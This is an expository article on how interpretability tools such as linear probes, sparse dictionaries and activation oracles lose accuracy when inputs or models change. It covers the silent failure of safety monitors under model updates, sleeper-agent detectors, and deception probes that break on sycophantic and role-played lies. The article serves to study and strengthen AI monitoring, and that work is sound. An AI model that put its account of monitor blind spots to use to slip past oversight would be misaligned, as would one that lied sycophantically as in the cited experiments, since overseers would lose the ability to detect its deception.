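# How probes, sparse dictionaries and learned explainers hold up when inputs or models change

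## What trained interpretability tools are and how they go out of date

Interpretability research studies what AI models compute internally. A large language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers, commonly a few dozen. At each layer, it computes a long vector of numbers, called an activation, for every token. Most current language models are transformers, in which each layer adds its output to a running sum called the residual stream. Interpretability tools usually take their activations from this stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes it as a shared channel through which the parts of the model exchange information.

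An activation in a mid-sized model has about 4,000 numbers, and a single unit often responds to several unrelated concepts, so nobody can interpret an activation by looking at it. Researchers train tools to interpret it instead. They fit each tool to one model and one dataset, then use it on different data and often on later versions of the model. A frozen tool is one that nobody has adjusted for the new data or model.

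### Five kinds of tool

The simplest tool is the probe, a small classifier that takes an activation and predicts some property of the input. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which safe requests use the same alarming words as unsafe ones ("How can I kill a Python process?" is safe). Training produces a vector of weights *w* and an offset *b*, and the probe's score for an activation *x* is *w·x + b*. A high score means the request looks unsafe. Developers like to use probes as monitors because the model has already computed the activation and the score takes very little extra computation.

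A sparse dictionary is trained without labels, on activations collected over a large body of text. Training searches for a set of directions, called features, such that a few of them added together come close to any given activation. There are usually several times as many features as the activation has dimensions. The most common kind of dictionary, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), reconstructs the activation at one point in the model. A transcoder instead predicts the output of one component of a layer from that component's input. For each activation, the dictionary returns a short list of active features with their strengths. Researchers label the features by looking at the texts that activate them, and use the features to find out what a model represents when they don't know in advance what to look for.

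A surrogate model is a readable model, such as a linear formula, fitted to a complex model's answers on many inputs. Fitting it doesn't require the complex model's activations, and a linear formula's coefficients then serve as the explanation. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) separates local surrogates, which have to match the complex model only near one input, from global ones, which have to match it everywhere and may smooth over real differences between regions. LIME, the best-known local method, samples variations of one input and fits a simple model to the complex model's answers on them. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) notes that this random sampling can make the explanation unstable.

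An amortized explainer is a neural network that has learned from many inputs to produce attribution scores, which measure how much each part of an input mattered, in a single pass. Its main advantage is speed. *Efficient XAI Techniques* (Chuang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compares methods on a dataset with 13 input features. A standard method that samples 4,000 orderings of the features took about one second per case, while an amortized explainer took 0.00015 seconds, with a somewhat larger error.

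The newest kind of tool answers in words. An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations in its prompt, along with a question about them. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues trained oracles on roughly a million examples, in which the oracle answered questions about a model's instructions, did yes-or-no classification, or guessed the text just before or after a given activation. They tested the oracles on models fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier interpretability technique. Its training had included no activations from fine-tuned models, so this use depends on the oracle working on a changed model without being retrained. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) lists activation oracles and SAE features among the practical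 tools the company tried in its alignment assessment of the model.

All of this differs from simply running the model again. In direct ablation, an investigator removes one part of the input, or one component of the model, and records how the output changes. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, write the effect of token *i* as

α<sub>i</sub> = ℓ(x) − ℓ(x without token i),

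where ℓ is the model's raw score for the output in question. There is no training set here for new inputs to drift away from, and if the model changes, the next run uses the changed model. The price is one extra run per token, and far more for methods that test combinations: exact Shapley values, a standard way of sharing out credit among features, need a number of runs that doubles with every feature added. Ablation also has a weakness of its own. A text with a hole in it may be unlike anything in the model's training data, in which case the measured change reflects the model's reaction to a strange input as much as the importance of the missing word.

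LIME falls between the two groups because it trains a new surrogate model for every input. A LIME explanation therefore goes out of date only when someone applies it to other inputs or keeps using it after the model being explained has changed.

### Three measures

The usual measure for probes is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose a probe gives three harmful prompts the scores 9, 8 and 4, and four benign prompts the scores 7, 3, 2 and 1. Pairing each harmful prompt with each benign one makes twelve pairs. The harmful prompt scores higher in every pair except 4 against 7, so the AUROC is 11/12, or about 0.92. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

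AUROC averages over every possible threshold, but a working monitor uses only one, which has to be strict because benign requests vastly outnumber harmful ones. Recall at a fixed false-positive rate measures the share of harmful prompts caught at such a threshold. If 10 of 1,000 benign prompts exceed the threshold, the false-positive rate is 1%, and if 150 of 200 harmful prompts also exceed it, recall at that rate is 75%. The two measures can fall by very different amounts. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested frozen probes for harmful requests on updated models and found a median loss of only 0.024 in AUROC but ten percentage points in recall at a 1% false-positive rate.

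A sparse dictionary's reconstruction error is the squared distance between an activation and the dictionary's approximation of it. If the activation is (3, 4) and the dictionary returns (3, 3), the error is 0² + 1² = 1, or 4% of the activation's squared length of 25. Papers often instead report explained variance, the share of the variation among activations that the reconstruction captures.

### Input shift and model change

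After a tool is frozen, either the inputs or the model can change. In input shift, the model stays the same but the inputs differ from the tool's training data in topic, style or language. In model change, the inputs stay the same but the developer has fine-tuned the model, distilled it (trained it on another model's outputs), quantized it (stored its weights in fewer bits) or replaced it. In practice, a tool can handle one kind of change and fail under the other, so passing a test of one is weak evidence about the other.

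Tsatsos's probes held up better when the model changed than when the inputs did. Their AUROC on XSTest changed by no more than about 0.01 when they were applied unchanged to versions of four models that had been distilled from a stronger reasoning model, although the direction separating safe from unsafe prompts had turned by 30 to 35 degrees. On the original models, AUROC fell from around 0.9 on XSTest to between 0.67 and 0.84 on another benchmark, OR-Bench. A threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench.

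The reverse case comes from work on "sleeper agents", models trained to behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. Barez and colleagues recount how MacDiarmid and colleagues built a detector from a few generic question-and-answer pairs, such as whether the assistant is doing something dangerous, with the answers yes and no. The detector picked out triggered prompts with an AUROC above 0.99 despite a large input shift, since the pairs contained neither the trigger nor the bad behavior. But Tsatsos points out that the directions such detectors use did not carry over from one base model to another.

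Two separately trained models need not share a coordinate system, so it is unsurprising when a tool trained on one fails on the other. Milder changes, such as fine-tuning, can also degrade a tool. Duan kept the test prompts fixed and fine-tuned the model the probe was trained on. Depending on the fine-tuning method, 43% to 54% of the probe-and-update combinations lost at least 0.05 in AUROC. A frozen tool is stale when its performance has dropped because the model changed, whether or not the model still holds the information. Fresh probes trained on the updated activations recovered most of the loss, which fits the suggestion in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) that the updated model may still encode the distinction even though the old probe can no longer detect it.

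### Accuracy, faithfulness and calibration

Saying that a tool has stopped working can mean several things. The simplest is that it has become less accurate. For example, a probe might label a harmless request as harmful. Accuracy here means agreement with the facts, or at least with a set of trusted labels.

Faithfulness is judged against the model itself. Madsen and colleagues define an explanation as faithful if its scores predict, within some tolerance, the effects of intervening on the model, and if training has prepared the model for that kind of intervention. For example, if an attribution method gives a word a score of 2, removing the word should lower the output by about 2. If the output falls by only 0.1, the explanation is unfaithful, even if it looks sensible.

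A tool can have high fidelity, meaning that it closely matches a model's outputs, and still predict real outcomes less accurately than the model does. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) fitted a linear surrogate to a neural network that predicts medical insurance costs. The surrogate captured 92% of the variance in the network's predictions but only 67% of the variance in actual costs, compared with 87% for the network and 78% for an ordinary linear model trained directly on the data. The surrogate missed whatever made the network better than a linear model.

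A surrogate's fidelity also depends on the inputs used to measure it. In a second experiment, Eshbaugh trained a house-price network and its surrogate on the middle 80% of the income range, where fidelity was about 0.65. Fidelity fell to 0.289 on the lowest-income tenth. On the highest-income tenth it stayed at about 0.65 while the network's own error rose by nearly 80%, so a check on fidelity alone would have missed the increase. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) also points out that the same local surrogate can get different scores depending on where the evaluator samples.

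A sparse dictionary's low reconstruction error is easily mistaken for faithfulness. Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, generated artificial data from features they had chosen, so they could count how many a dictionary found. Three of the four leading designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features.

Probes raise the converse problem, because they can be accurate without being faithful. A probe shows that information is present in an activation, but the model may never use it. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on a model's final layer recovered the right answer in 74% of the trials where the model had picked the wrong one.

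*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) uses interventions to test whether the features a probe relies on also affect the model's answers. It splits a true/false probe for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into SAE features and ranks them by their weight in the probe and by their influence on the model's answer. The two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped the model's answer up to 27% of the time, compared with 6% for features that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random features.

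A monitor that flags harmful requests only needs to be accurate, and Barez and colleagues defend probes for that use. Someone who wants to explain or change the model's behavior needs a tool that is faithful to the model.

The kind of calibration that matters for monitors concerns the threshold. For the seven prompts above, a threshold of 7.5 flags two of the three harmful prompts and no benign ones. If an update adds 1 to every score, the ranking stays the same and the AUROC is still 0.92, but the benign prompt that scored 7 now scores 8, so the monitor flags one of the four benign prompts.

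*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) found that a probe's false-positive rate can rise sharply when a publicly released model is updated and the probe's threshold stays fixed. The thresholds were set to flag 1% of benign prompts. In the worst case the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, or about 151,000 false alarms per million benign requests instead of the expected 10,000. AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of the 18 main comparisons. The error can also go the other way, so that the monitor lets through more than its operator intended. Evaluators who measure recall at a fixed false-positive rate commonly reset the threshold on the new data, which hides both errors.

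### Why nothing looks wrong

A trained interpretability tool gives no error message when it becomes unreliable, because its arithmetic works on any input of the right size. A probe multiplies and adds, so it gives a score to every vector of the right length, including vectors unlike any in its training set. One common type of sparse autoencoder keeps the *k* strongest features for every activation, so it always returns features. A silent failure is a loss of accuracy or faithfulness that leaves the output looking normal.

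Confidence scores are a poor warning that a probe has stopped working. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, trained a toxicity classifier on a language model's embeddings (activations that summarize a whole text) and then perturbed the embeddings to simulate a model update. AUROC fell from at least 0.85 to 0.50, which is chance level. Average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and confidence was above 0.8 for 72% of the errors. This happens because random noise can flip the sign of a probe's score without reducing its magnitude, and confidence depends on the magnitude.

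Because the disturbance was simulated, the experiment is better evidence of how silence arises than of how often it does. The disturbance was also larger than the paper's description suggests. The paper describes noise of 0.02 as a drift of about one degree, but by its formula for random noise, 0.02 in each of 896 coordinates adds up to a disturbance about 0.6 times as long as the embedding.

Dictionaries can pass their usual quality checks even when the underlying model has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights. In many settings, these dictionaries scored about as well as those from trained models, both on reconstruction and on automatic ratings of how well a feature's description fits it.

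Activation oracles answer in fluent prose, which makes their failures even harder to spot. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) separates what an activation contains from what the oracle can put into words, because a concept can be present in the activation but never appear in the answer. Vague answers also hide errors. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a test of publicly released oracles on safety tasks in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check.

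## What theory predicts for a frozen probe or dictionary

Probes and sparse dictionaries are simple enough that researchers can work out mathematically when they should fail. A probe is a weighted sum, and a simplified dictionary is a projection onto a few directions. The same geometric analysis applies to input shift and model change, because in both cases the frozen tool receives activations with a different distribution from those it was trained on.

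### A probe responds to one direction

If an update moves an activation *x* by a vector *v*, the probe's score *w·x + b* changes by *w·v*, which is zero when *v* is perpendicular to *w*. If activations have 4,096 numbers, 4,095 independent directions are perpendicular to *w*, and a random movement of length 1 has a component of about 1/√4,096, or 1/64, along *w*. An update can therefore move activations a long way while hardly changing the probe's scores.

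A small example shows which movements do matter. Suppose *w* has length 1, *b* is 0, and the threshold is 0. Harmful prompts lie on average at +1 along *w* and benign prompts at −1. Within each class, the activations vary normally around the mean, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in every direction. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, use a textbook formula for this situation:

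AUROC = Φ(SNR/√2), with SNR = *w·δ*/σ.

*δ* is the vector from the benign mean to the harmful mean, σ is the standard deviation of the scores within a class, and Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is 2/0.5 = 4, so the AUROC is Φ(2.83), or 0.998. A benign prompt crosses the threshold only if its noise exceeds two standard deviations, which happens 2.3% of the time.

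Suppose an update rotates the axis between the two class means by 30 degrees. Each mean's component along *w* shrinks from 1 to cos 30°, or 0.87. The SNR falls to 3.46 and the AUROC to 0.993. If the update also adds 0.6 along *w* to every activation, the AUROC stays at 0.993 because every score rises equally. But the average benign score is now −0.27, about half a standard deviation below the threshold, so the probe flags about 30% of benign prompts.

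| State of the model | AUROC | Benign prompts flagged | Harmful prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.998 | 2.3% | 97.7% |
| Class axis turned by 30° | 0.993 | 4.2% | 95.8% |
| Turned, with +0.6 along *w* | 0.993 | 30% | 99.8% |
| Turned, with −0.6 along *w* | 0.993 | 0.2% | 70% |

The rotation lowers recall much more than AUROC, even if someone resets the threshold so that it still flags exactly 1% of benign prompts. Recall falls from 95% to 87%, while AUROC falls by only 0.005. When two classes are already well separated, AUROC is close to its maximum, and a loss of separation barely changes it. Duan's finding that recall fell much more than AUROC fits this pattern.

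A change in spread can also push benign prompts over the threshold. If the benign scores in the original model kept their mean of −1 but their standard deviation grew from 0.5 to 0.7, the false-positive rate would rise from 2.3% to 7.7%. Shire and Kim tested whether the mean and spread of benign scores are enough to account for changes in the false-positive rate after real updates. In 63 preregistered comparisons, these two numbers accounted for the change to within a factor of 1.5 about 90% of the time, and 77% of the time in the 22 comparisons where the rate had moved. The calculation uses scores from the updated model, so it can explain a failure but can't forecast one before the update exists.

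### Why the angle between two probes misleads

A frozen probe and a fresh one trained on the new activations can agree on nearly everything even when the angle between them is large, so a large angle doesn't show that the frozen probe has failed. Suppose activations have a standard deviation of 1 in one coordinate and 0.01 in another. Probes with weights (1, 0) and (1, 3) are 72 degrees apart, but their scores are almost identical because the second coordinate hardly varies, even when tripled.

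Ying and colleagues instead use the Mahalanobis cosine similarity,

MCS(*u*, *v*) = *u*ᵀΣ*v* / √(*u*ᵀΣ*u* · *v*ᵀΣ*v*),

where *u* and *v* are the two probes' weight vectors and Σ is the covariance matrix of the new activations, which records how much they vary in each direction and how the coordinates vary together. This quantity is simply the correlation between the two probes' scores on the new data. In the example with the 30-degree turn, the ordinary cosine between the frozen probe and a fresh one is 0.87, but their scores have a correlation of 0.97.

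*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), an earlier paper by the same three researchers and a colleague, found that activations made up of 8,192 numbers effectively varied in fewer than 100 dimensions. That leaves thousands of dimensions in which two probes can differ without consequence. The weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in how well truth probes ranked statements from other datasets, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

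Ying and colleagues then derived why the relationship is so tight. Let *s* be the frozen probe's SNR on the new data and *z* the highest SNR that any direction could reach there. If the two classes are equally common,

MCS = (*s*/*z*) · √((1 + *z*²/4) / (1 + *s*²/4)),

which approaches *s*/√(4 + *s*²) when *z* is large. Both this expression and the formula for AUROC are S-shaped curves in *s*. Their bends nearly cancel, so AUROC rises almost in a straight line with MCS. In tests on three models and 24 datasets, the line explained at least 93% of the variation in every condition, while the ordinary cosine explained as little as 6%.

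The formula fits less well when the classes are very unequal in size, as they are for a monitor that looks for rare harmful requests, or when the reference probe is just the difference between the two class means. Training a reference probe also requires labeled examples of the new data, and anyone who has those can measure the frozen probe's AUROC directly. The formula is therefore more useful for explaining results than for checking a probe. It explains why Tsatsos's probes still worked after the safety direction had turned.

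### Which changes should be harmless

The example assumes normal distributions. Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, prove a result that doesn't. They consider rules that are sparse, meaning that they depend on at most *k* of the *n* available features. Let *f* be the true rule, *h* the learned rule, and *A* the set of features that at least one of them uses. Let *D* be the distribution of the training inputs, *D′* the distribution of the new ones, and *D<sub>A</sub>* and *D′<sub>A</sub>* the joint distributions of the features in *A*. Then, with enough training examples,

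if *D′<sub>A</sub>* = *D<sub>A</sub>*, then Pr<sub>*D′*</sub>[*h*(*x*) ≠ *f*(*x*)] = Pr<sub>*D*</sub>[*h*(*x*) ≠ *f*(*x*)] ≤ ε.

A sparse rule transfers to any new distribution that matches the old one on the features that the rule or the truth depends on. All other features can change arbitrarily, even to values that never occurred in training. The equality holds because whether *h* and *f* disagree on an input depends only on the features in *A*. If those features have the same distribution as before, disagreements are exactly as common as before.

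The bound ε on the error holds with probability at least 1 − δ for every sparse rule that fits all *m* training examples, provided that

*m* ≥ *C* · ((*d* + *k* log *n*)/ε) · log(1/(δε)).

*C* is a constant and *d* is the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a family of rules is. The term *k* log *n* is there because we don't know in advance which features matter.

The match doesn't have to be exact. Suppose every event with probability at least ε under the new distribution of the features in *A* had at least *r* times that probability in training. Then the theorem still holds but requires roughly 1/*r* times as many examples. If the new inputs regularly contain combinations of relevant features that never appeared in training, *r* is zero and the guarantee no longer holds.

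A linear probe usually gives some weight to every coordinate, so it isn't sparse in this sense. But it depends on only one direction, *w*, and Aaronson and colleagues prove a version of the theorem for that case. If the truth also depends on a single direction, *w\**, then *A* is the plane containing *w* and *w\**. Only the distribution of activations within that plane has to match, and the other 4,094 dimensions can change.

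The sample requirement is much less encouraging, because linear rules in *n* dimensions have a VC dimension of *n* + 1. Even ignoring the constant and the logarithm, an error of 1% in 4,096 dimensions requires about 400,000 examples, and Tsatsos had only 450 prompts. For probes trained on so few examples, the useful part of the theorem is the equality, which needs no minimum number of examples. If the plane matches, the error on the new distribution will be the same as on the old one.

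### What happens to a probe with a spurious feature

The match has to include the features that the learned rule uses, even if they are irrelevant to the correct answer. Aaronson and colleagues give an example with two binary features. The correct answer is *x*₁, and *x*₂ is 0 throughout training. The rule "*x*₁ XOR *x*₂", which flips *x*₁ whenever *x*₂ is 1, makes no mistakes in training. If *x*₂ is always 1 afterwards, the rule is always wrong, although nothing about *x*₁ has changed.

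A linear probe can rely on a spurious feature even though it can't compute XOR. Suppose one direction in a model's activations represents harmful intent and another represents alarming vocabulary, each with the value +1 or −1. In the training set, every harmful prompt uses alarming words and no benign prompt does. A probe that computes 0.3 × intent + 0.7 × vocabulary classifies every training prompt correctly, and so does a probe with the two weights swapped.

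The new prompts include "How can I kill a Python process?", with intent −1 and vocabulary +1. The vocabulary-heavy probe scores it +0.4 and flags it, but scores a politely worded harmful request −0.4 and lets it through. The other probe classifies both correctly. No test on the original distribution could have distinguished the two probes. Monitoring each feature separately would not help either, because half the prompts might be harmful and half might use alarming words both before and after the change. The change is in how often harmful intent and alarming words occur together, and the theorem's condition applies to the joint distribution.

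Aaronson and colleagues illustrate the danger with census data. They trained models to predict whether Californians earned more than $50,000, then tested them on Texans. The data had 711 columns, and a penalty controlled how many each model used. Accuracy in Texas peaked at 86.8% with about 100 columns and fell to 77.3% with about 700. Accuracy on Californians held out from training was 87.5% with about 100 columns and 87.6% with about 700, so a test within California would have slightly favored the model that did much worse in Texas. The researchers present this as an illustration rather than a test of the theorem, because they don't know which features the truth depends on.

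The theorem applies better to input shift than to model change. It assumes that the true rule stays the same function of the activation, but a model update can change the activation for the same prompt and so move the true direction, as in the 30-degree example. Another version of the theorem allows for this. If the distributions match on the relevant directions, the new error is at most opt + λ + ε, where opt is the lowest error of any rule in the family on the old data and λ is the lowest sum of old and new error that a single rule can achieve. After a mild rotation, one direction can work for both models, so λ is small. Two separately trained models may share no such direction, and then the bound guarantees very little.

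### A dictionary covers a subspace

A probe needs only one direction to stay in place, but a dictionary has to cover all the directions in which activations mainly vary. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes these directions with the second-moment matrix *M* = E[*hh*ᵀ], where *h* is an activation and E is the average over inputs. The eigenvectors of *M* are perpendicular directions, and each eigenvalue is the mean squared length of the activations along its eigenvector. The active subspace is the span of the *r* eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues.

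Let Π<sub>old</sub> and Π<sub>new</sub> be the matrices that project an activation onto the active subspaces for the old and new inputs, and let Π<sub>dec</sub> be the projection onto the *r* strongest directions of the dictionary. Lim and colleagues define the faithfulness gap as

Δ(Π<sub>dec</sub>) = ‖Π<sub>new</sub> − Π<sub>dec</sub>‖,

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. In terms of the angles θ<sub>i</sub> between the two subspaces, Δ² = 2 Σ sin²θ<sub>i</sub>. The gap is 0 if the subspaces coincide and √(2*r*) if they are perpendicular.

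Proposition 1 limits how far the active subspace can turn:

Δ(Π<sub>old</sub>) ≤ (2/γ<sub>old</sub>) · ‖*M*<sub>new</sub> − *M*<sub>old</sub>‖.

The eigengap γ<sub>old</sub> is the difference between the *r*-th and (*r* + 1)-th eigenvalues of *M*<sub>old</sub>. If it is small, the last direction inside the subspace is barely stronger than the first one outside, so a slight change in the inputs can swap them.

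Proposition 2 connects the gap to the information lost. Let *L*(Π) = E‖*h* − Π*h*‖² be the projection loss on the new inputs, the average squared length of whatever the projection leaves out. Then

(γ<sub>new</sub>/2) · Δ² ≤ *L*(Π<sub>dec</sub>) − *L*(Π<sub>new</sub>) ≤ ((λ₁ − λ<sub>d</sub>)/2) · Δ²,

where Δ is the gap of the dictionary, γ<sub>new</sub> is the eigengap for the new inputs, and λ₁ and λ<sub>d</sub> are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of *M*<sub>new</sub>. The middle expression is the avoidable loss, because no subspace with *r* dimensions loses less than the active one. The proposition holds because a misaligned dictionary gives up part of the strong directions and covers the same amount of weak ones instead. Each unit of this exchange costs at least the eigengap and at most the difference between the strongest and weakest directions.

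Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, arrive at the same inequality for a dictionary that stays frozen while its model changes. They call the avoidable loss the staleness penalty:

*S* = *L*(*P*<sub>old</sub>) − *L*(*P*<sub>new</sub>).

*P*<sub>old</sub> is the projection that was best for the original model, *P*<sub>new</sub> is the best one for the updated model, and *L* is the loss on the updated model's activations. Gupte and colleagues give the bounds γ Σ sin²θ<sub>i</sub> ≤ *S* ≤ (λ₁ − λ<sub>d</sub>) Σ sin²θ<sub>i</sub>, which match Proposition 2 because Δ² is twice the sum of squared sines. The one difference is that they subtract the average activation first, so an update that adds the same vector to every activation can widen Lim's gap but doesn't affect the staleness penalty.

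Suppose, in a two-dimensional example, that the updated activations have eigenvalues of 4 and 1, and the dictionary can hold only one direction. The best choice is the direction with eigenvalue 4, which leaves a loss of 1. A frozen direction 30 degrees away captures 4·cos²30° + 1·sin²30° = 3.25 of the total of 5, which leaves a loss of 1.75. The staleness penalty is the difference between the two losses, 0.75, or (4 − 1)·sin²30°. The lower and upper bounds are equal here because there are only two eigenvalues.

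The penalty grows slowly at first. After one, two and three 10-degree turns in the same direction, the total penalty is 0.09, 0.35 and 0.75. A dictionary that lost almost nothing in one update can therefore lose much more in the next update of the same size.

A large rotation can also add little to the loss. If the eigenvalues were 4 and 3.9, even a 90-degree rotation would add only 0.1. Reconstruction can also get worse without the dictionary becoming stale. If an update adds 1 to both of the original eigenvalues, 4 and 1, and rotates nothing, the loss of a perfectly aligned dictionary doubles from 1 to 2. The loss of the best possible dictionary of that size doubles too, so retraining would gain nothing. Gupte and colleagues conclude that a change in the eigenvalues alone need not make a dictionary stale. It can do so if it changes their order. If the weaker direction's eigenvalue grows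 from 1 to 9 while the other stays at 4, a dictionary that covers only the formerly stronger direction has a loss of 9, compared with 4 for the best possible dictionary.

### The same reconstruction with different features

Retraining a stale dictionary can remove the penalty without bringing back the old features. Gupte and colleagues show this with a change of basis. Let the columns of *W* be the dictionary's directions, at right angles to each other, so that the feature strengths are *z* = *W*ᵀ*h* and the reconstruction is *WW*ᵀ*h*. Rotate the directions among themselves with an orthogonal matrix *Q* to get a new dictionary *W′* = *WQ*. Since *QQ*ᵀ is the identity,

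*W′W′*ᵀ = *WQQ*ᵀ*W*ᵀ = *WW*ᵀ.

The two dictionaries give identical reconstructions for every input, but the feature strengths are now *z′* = *Q*ᵀ*z*.

For example, one feature *z*₁ might be +1 if a text is about medicine and −1 if it isn't, while a second feature *z*₂ is independently +1 or −1 for some other topic. A rotation by 45 degrees gives *z′*₁ = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)/√2 and *z′*₂ = (*z*₂ − *z*₁)/√2. Half the time *z′*₁ is zero and a classifier that uses only this feature has to guess, so it is right 75% of the time instead of 100%. A classifier that uses both features still recovers *z*₁ exactly, as (*z′*₁ − *z′*₂)/√2, but a researcher will no longer find a single feature that represents medicine.

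Real dictionaries also learn to keep few features active, which the linear argument leaves out. Sparsity favors some bases over others, but not necessarily the one a researcher wants. In this example, the original dictionary always has two active features and the rotated one always has one, so sparsity would favor the rotated dictionary, which mixes the topics. Gupte and colleagues claim only that this kind of loss can happen after retraining, and they observed it in the smaller of the two language models they tested.

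### What the bounds leave out

Proposition 1 gives only an upper bound, which is often loose. In the two-dimensional example, suppose the old activations also had eigenvalues of 4 and 1, with the frozen direction as the stronger one. The matrix *M* then changed by 2.12, and the bound is 1.41, the largest gap possible for a single direction. The actual gap is 0.71. If the larger eigenvalue instead grew from 4 to 40 without rotation, the bound would be 24 and the actual gap would be zero. A large change in *M* is therefore a reason to check a dictionary, but it doesn't prove that the dictionary has failed.

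The proposition also concerns the old active subspace rather than the dictionary, so it implies little about a dictionary that was never close to that subspace. Lim and colleagues measured the gap between dictionary and active subspace for OpenAI's early language model GPT-2 Small, with *r* = 64, where the largest possible gap is 11.31. A transcoder's gap was 5.89 on the inputs it was trained for and 9.79 on financial filings. A sparse autoencoder's gap was already 9.76 on its original inputs and rose only to 10.98. The theory therefore describes the transcoder much better than the autoencoder.

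Projection loss is a simplification because it ignores the limit on how many features a dictionary can use at a time, which causes much of a real dictionary's error. The GPT-2 dictionaries have 24,576 features in a space of 768 dimensions, enough to reach every point if all of them could be active at once. Lim and colleagues can bound the effect on the model's predictions only by adding a separate term for the difference between the projection and the dictionary's actual reconstruction.

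The bounds also don't establish causal faithfulness, despite the name of the gap. The active subspace contains the directions in which activations are large, but the model's output may depend heavily on a direction in which they are small. Lim and colleagues' results show that closing the gap isn't enough. When they rotated a GPT-2 transcoder so that its gap fell from 7.63 to 0, removing its 32 most important features affected the model's output less than before, and the faithfulness score based on that test dropped from 0.74 to 0.44. A version that also refitted the features to the new activations scored 0.96, with a gap of 1.59.

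## Experiments on truth and deception probes with new kinds of statement

As the example with alarming vocabulary showed, a probe that relies on the wrong feature makes detectable errors only on cases where the right and wrong features disagree. Researchers have run many such tests on probes for false statements and lies. They train a probe on one kind of statement, freeze it, and test it on the other kinds. Repeating this for each kind gives a grid of AUROCs, with a row for each training set and a column for each test set. The diagonal shows how well each probe does on new examples of the kind it was trained on, and the other cells show how well it transfers to other kinds.

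Early truth probes transferred poorly. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested two published methods in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* and found that both "fail to generalize in very basic ways". Probes trained on affirmative statements failed on statements containing "not". They used LLaMA 30B, according to their post *Still no lie detector for LLMs*.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) explained the failure in *Truth is universal*. Activations contain one direction that tracks truth in general and another whose sign flips when a statement is negated. Let *t* be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let *p* be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The first direction carries *t* and the second carries *t·p*. If every training statement is affirmative, *t* and *t·p* are identical. A probe that computes 0.3 × *t* + 0.7 × *t·p* makes no mistakes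 in training, but its score on negated statements is −0.4 × *t*, so it labels true ones false. Training on both affirmative and negated statements makes the two directions distinguishable. The paper's classifier was correct on 94% of simple statements and 95% of more complex lies.

### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* extends the test by training probes on each of five kinds of truth in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and testing them on every kind. The five are definitional ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical, logical, fictional ("Peter Pan can fly") and ethical. Every probe scored above 0.95 on the kind it was trained on, and the probes transferred well among all five. For instance, a probe trained on definitions scored 0.99 on empirical facts.

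The exceptions were sycophantic and "expectation-inverted" lies, on each of which probes trained on the five kinds of truth scored only about 0.55. For sycophantic lies, the researchers recorded the model's answers to multiple-choice science questions, then asked again with a message from a supposed expert who favored a particular answer. They counted a lie when the model dropped its original answer to agree with the expert, which happened 8.5% of the time. For expectation-inverted lies, the researchers prompted the model to pretend to be dishonest. The user then expects a false statement, so they counted a true one as the lie.

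In the other direction, the probe trained on expectation-inverted lies scored about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth. The labels alone could produce this reversal, because the probe's training data labelled true statements as lies. If the probe had relied only on literal truth, it would have ranked every ordinary pair backwards and scored 0.

The researchers then trained one probe on all the datasets together, and on each dataset it did about as well as the best probe trained on a single kind of data. So one direction does separate honest from dishonest cases in every dataset, though training on a single kind of data doesn't find it.

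### Scores far below chance

A probe with an AUROC of 0.28 ranks the positive case higher in only 28% of pairs. Reversing the sign of every score would raise the AUROC to 0.72, so an AUROC far below 0.5 means the probe's direction is informative but points the wrong way. A monitor using this probe would do worse than chance, because it would pass the lies and flag the honest answers, often by a wide margin. Reversing the sign is not a general fix, because an operator needs labeled examples of the new lies to know that the probe is backwards, and the reversed probe would then fail on the lies it used to catch.

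In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) produced an almost complete reversal in a simple game. The prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which it should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival.

| Who asks | Secret bit | Answer the game calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |

With allies, the last two columns are identical, so a probe trained only on those trials could be tracking either the truth or the expected answer. With rivals, the columns are opposites, so if a probe's AUROC for the truth is *a* on those trials, its AUROC for the expected answer must be 1 − *a*.

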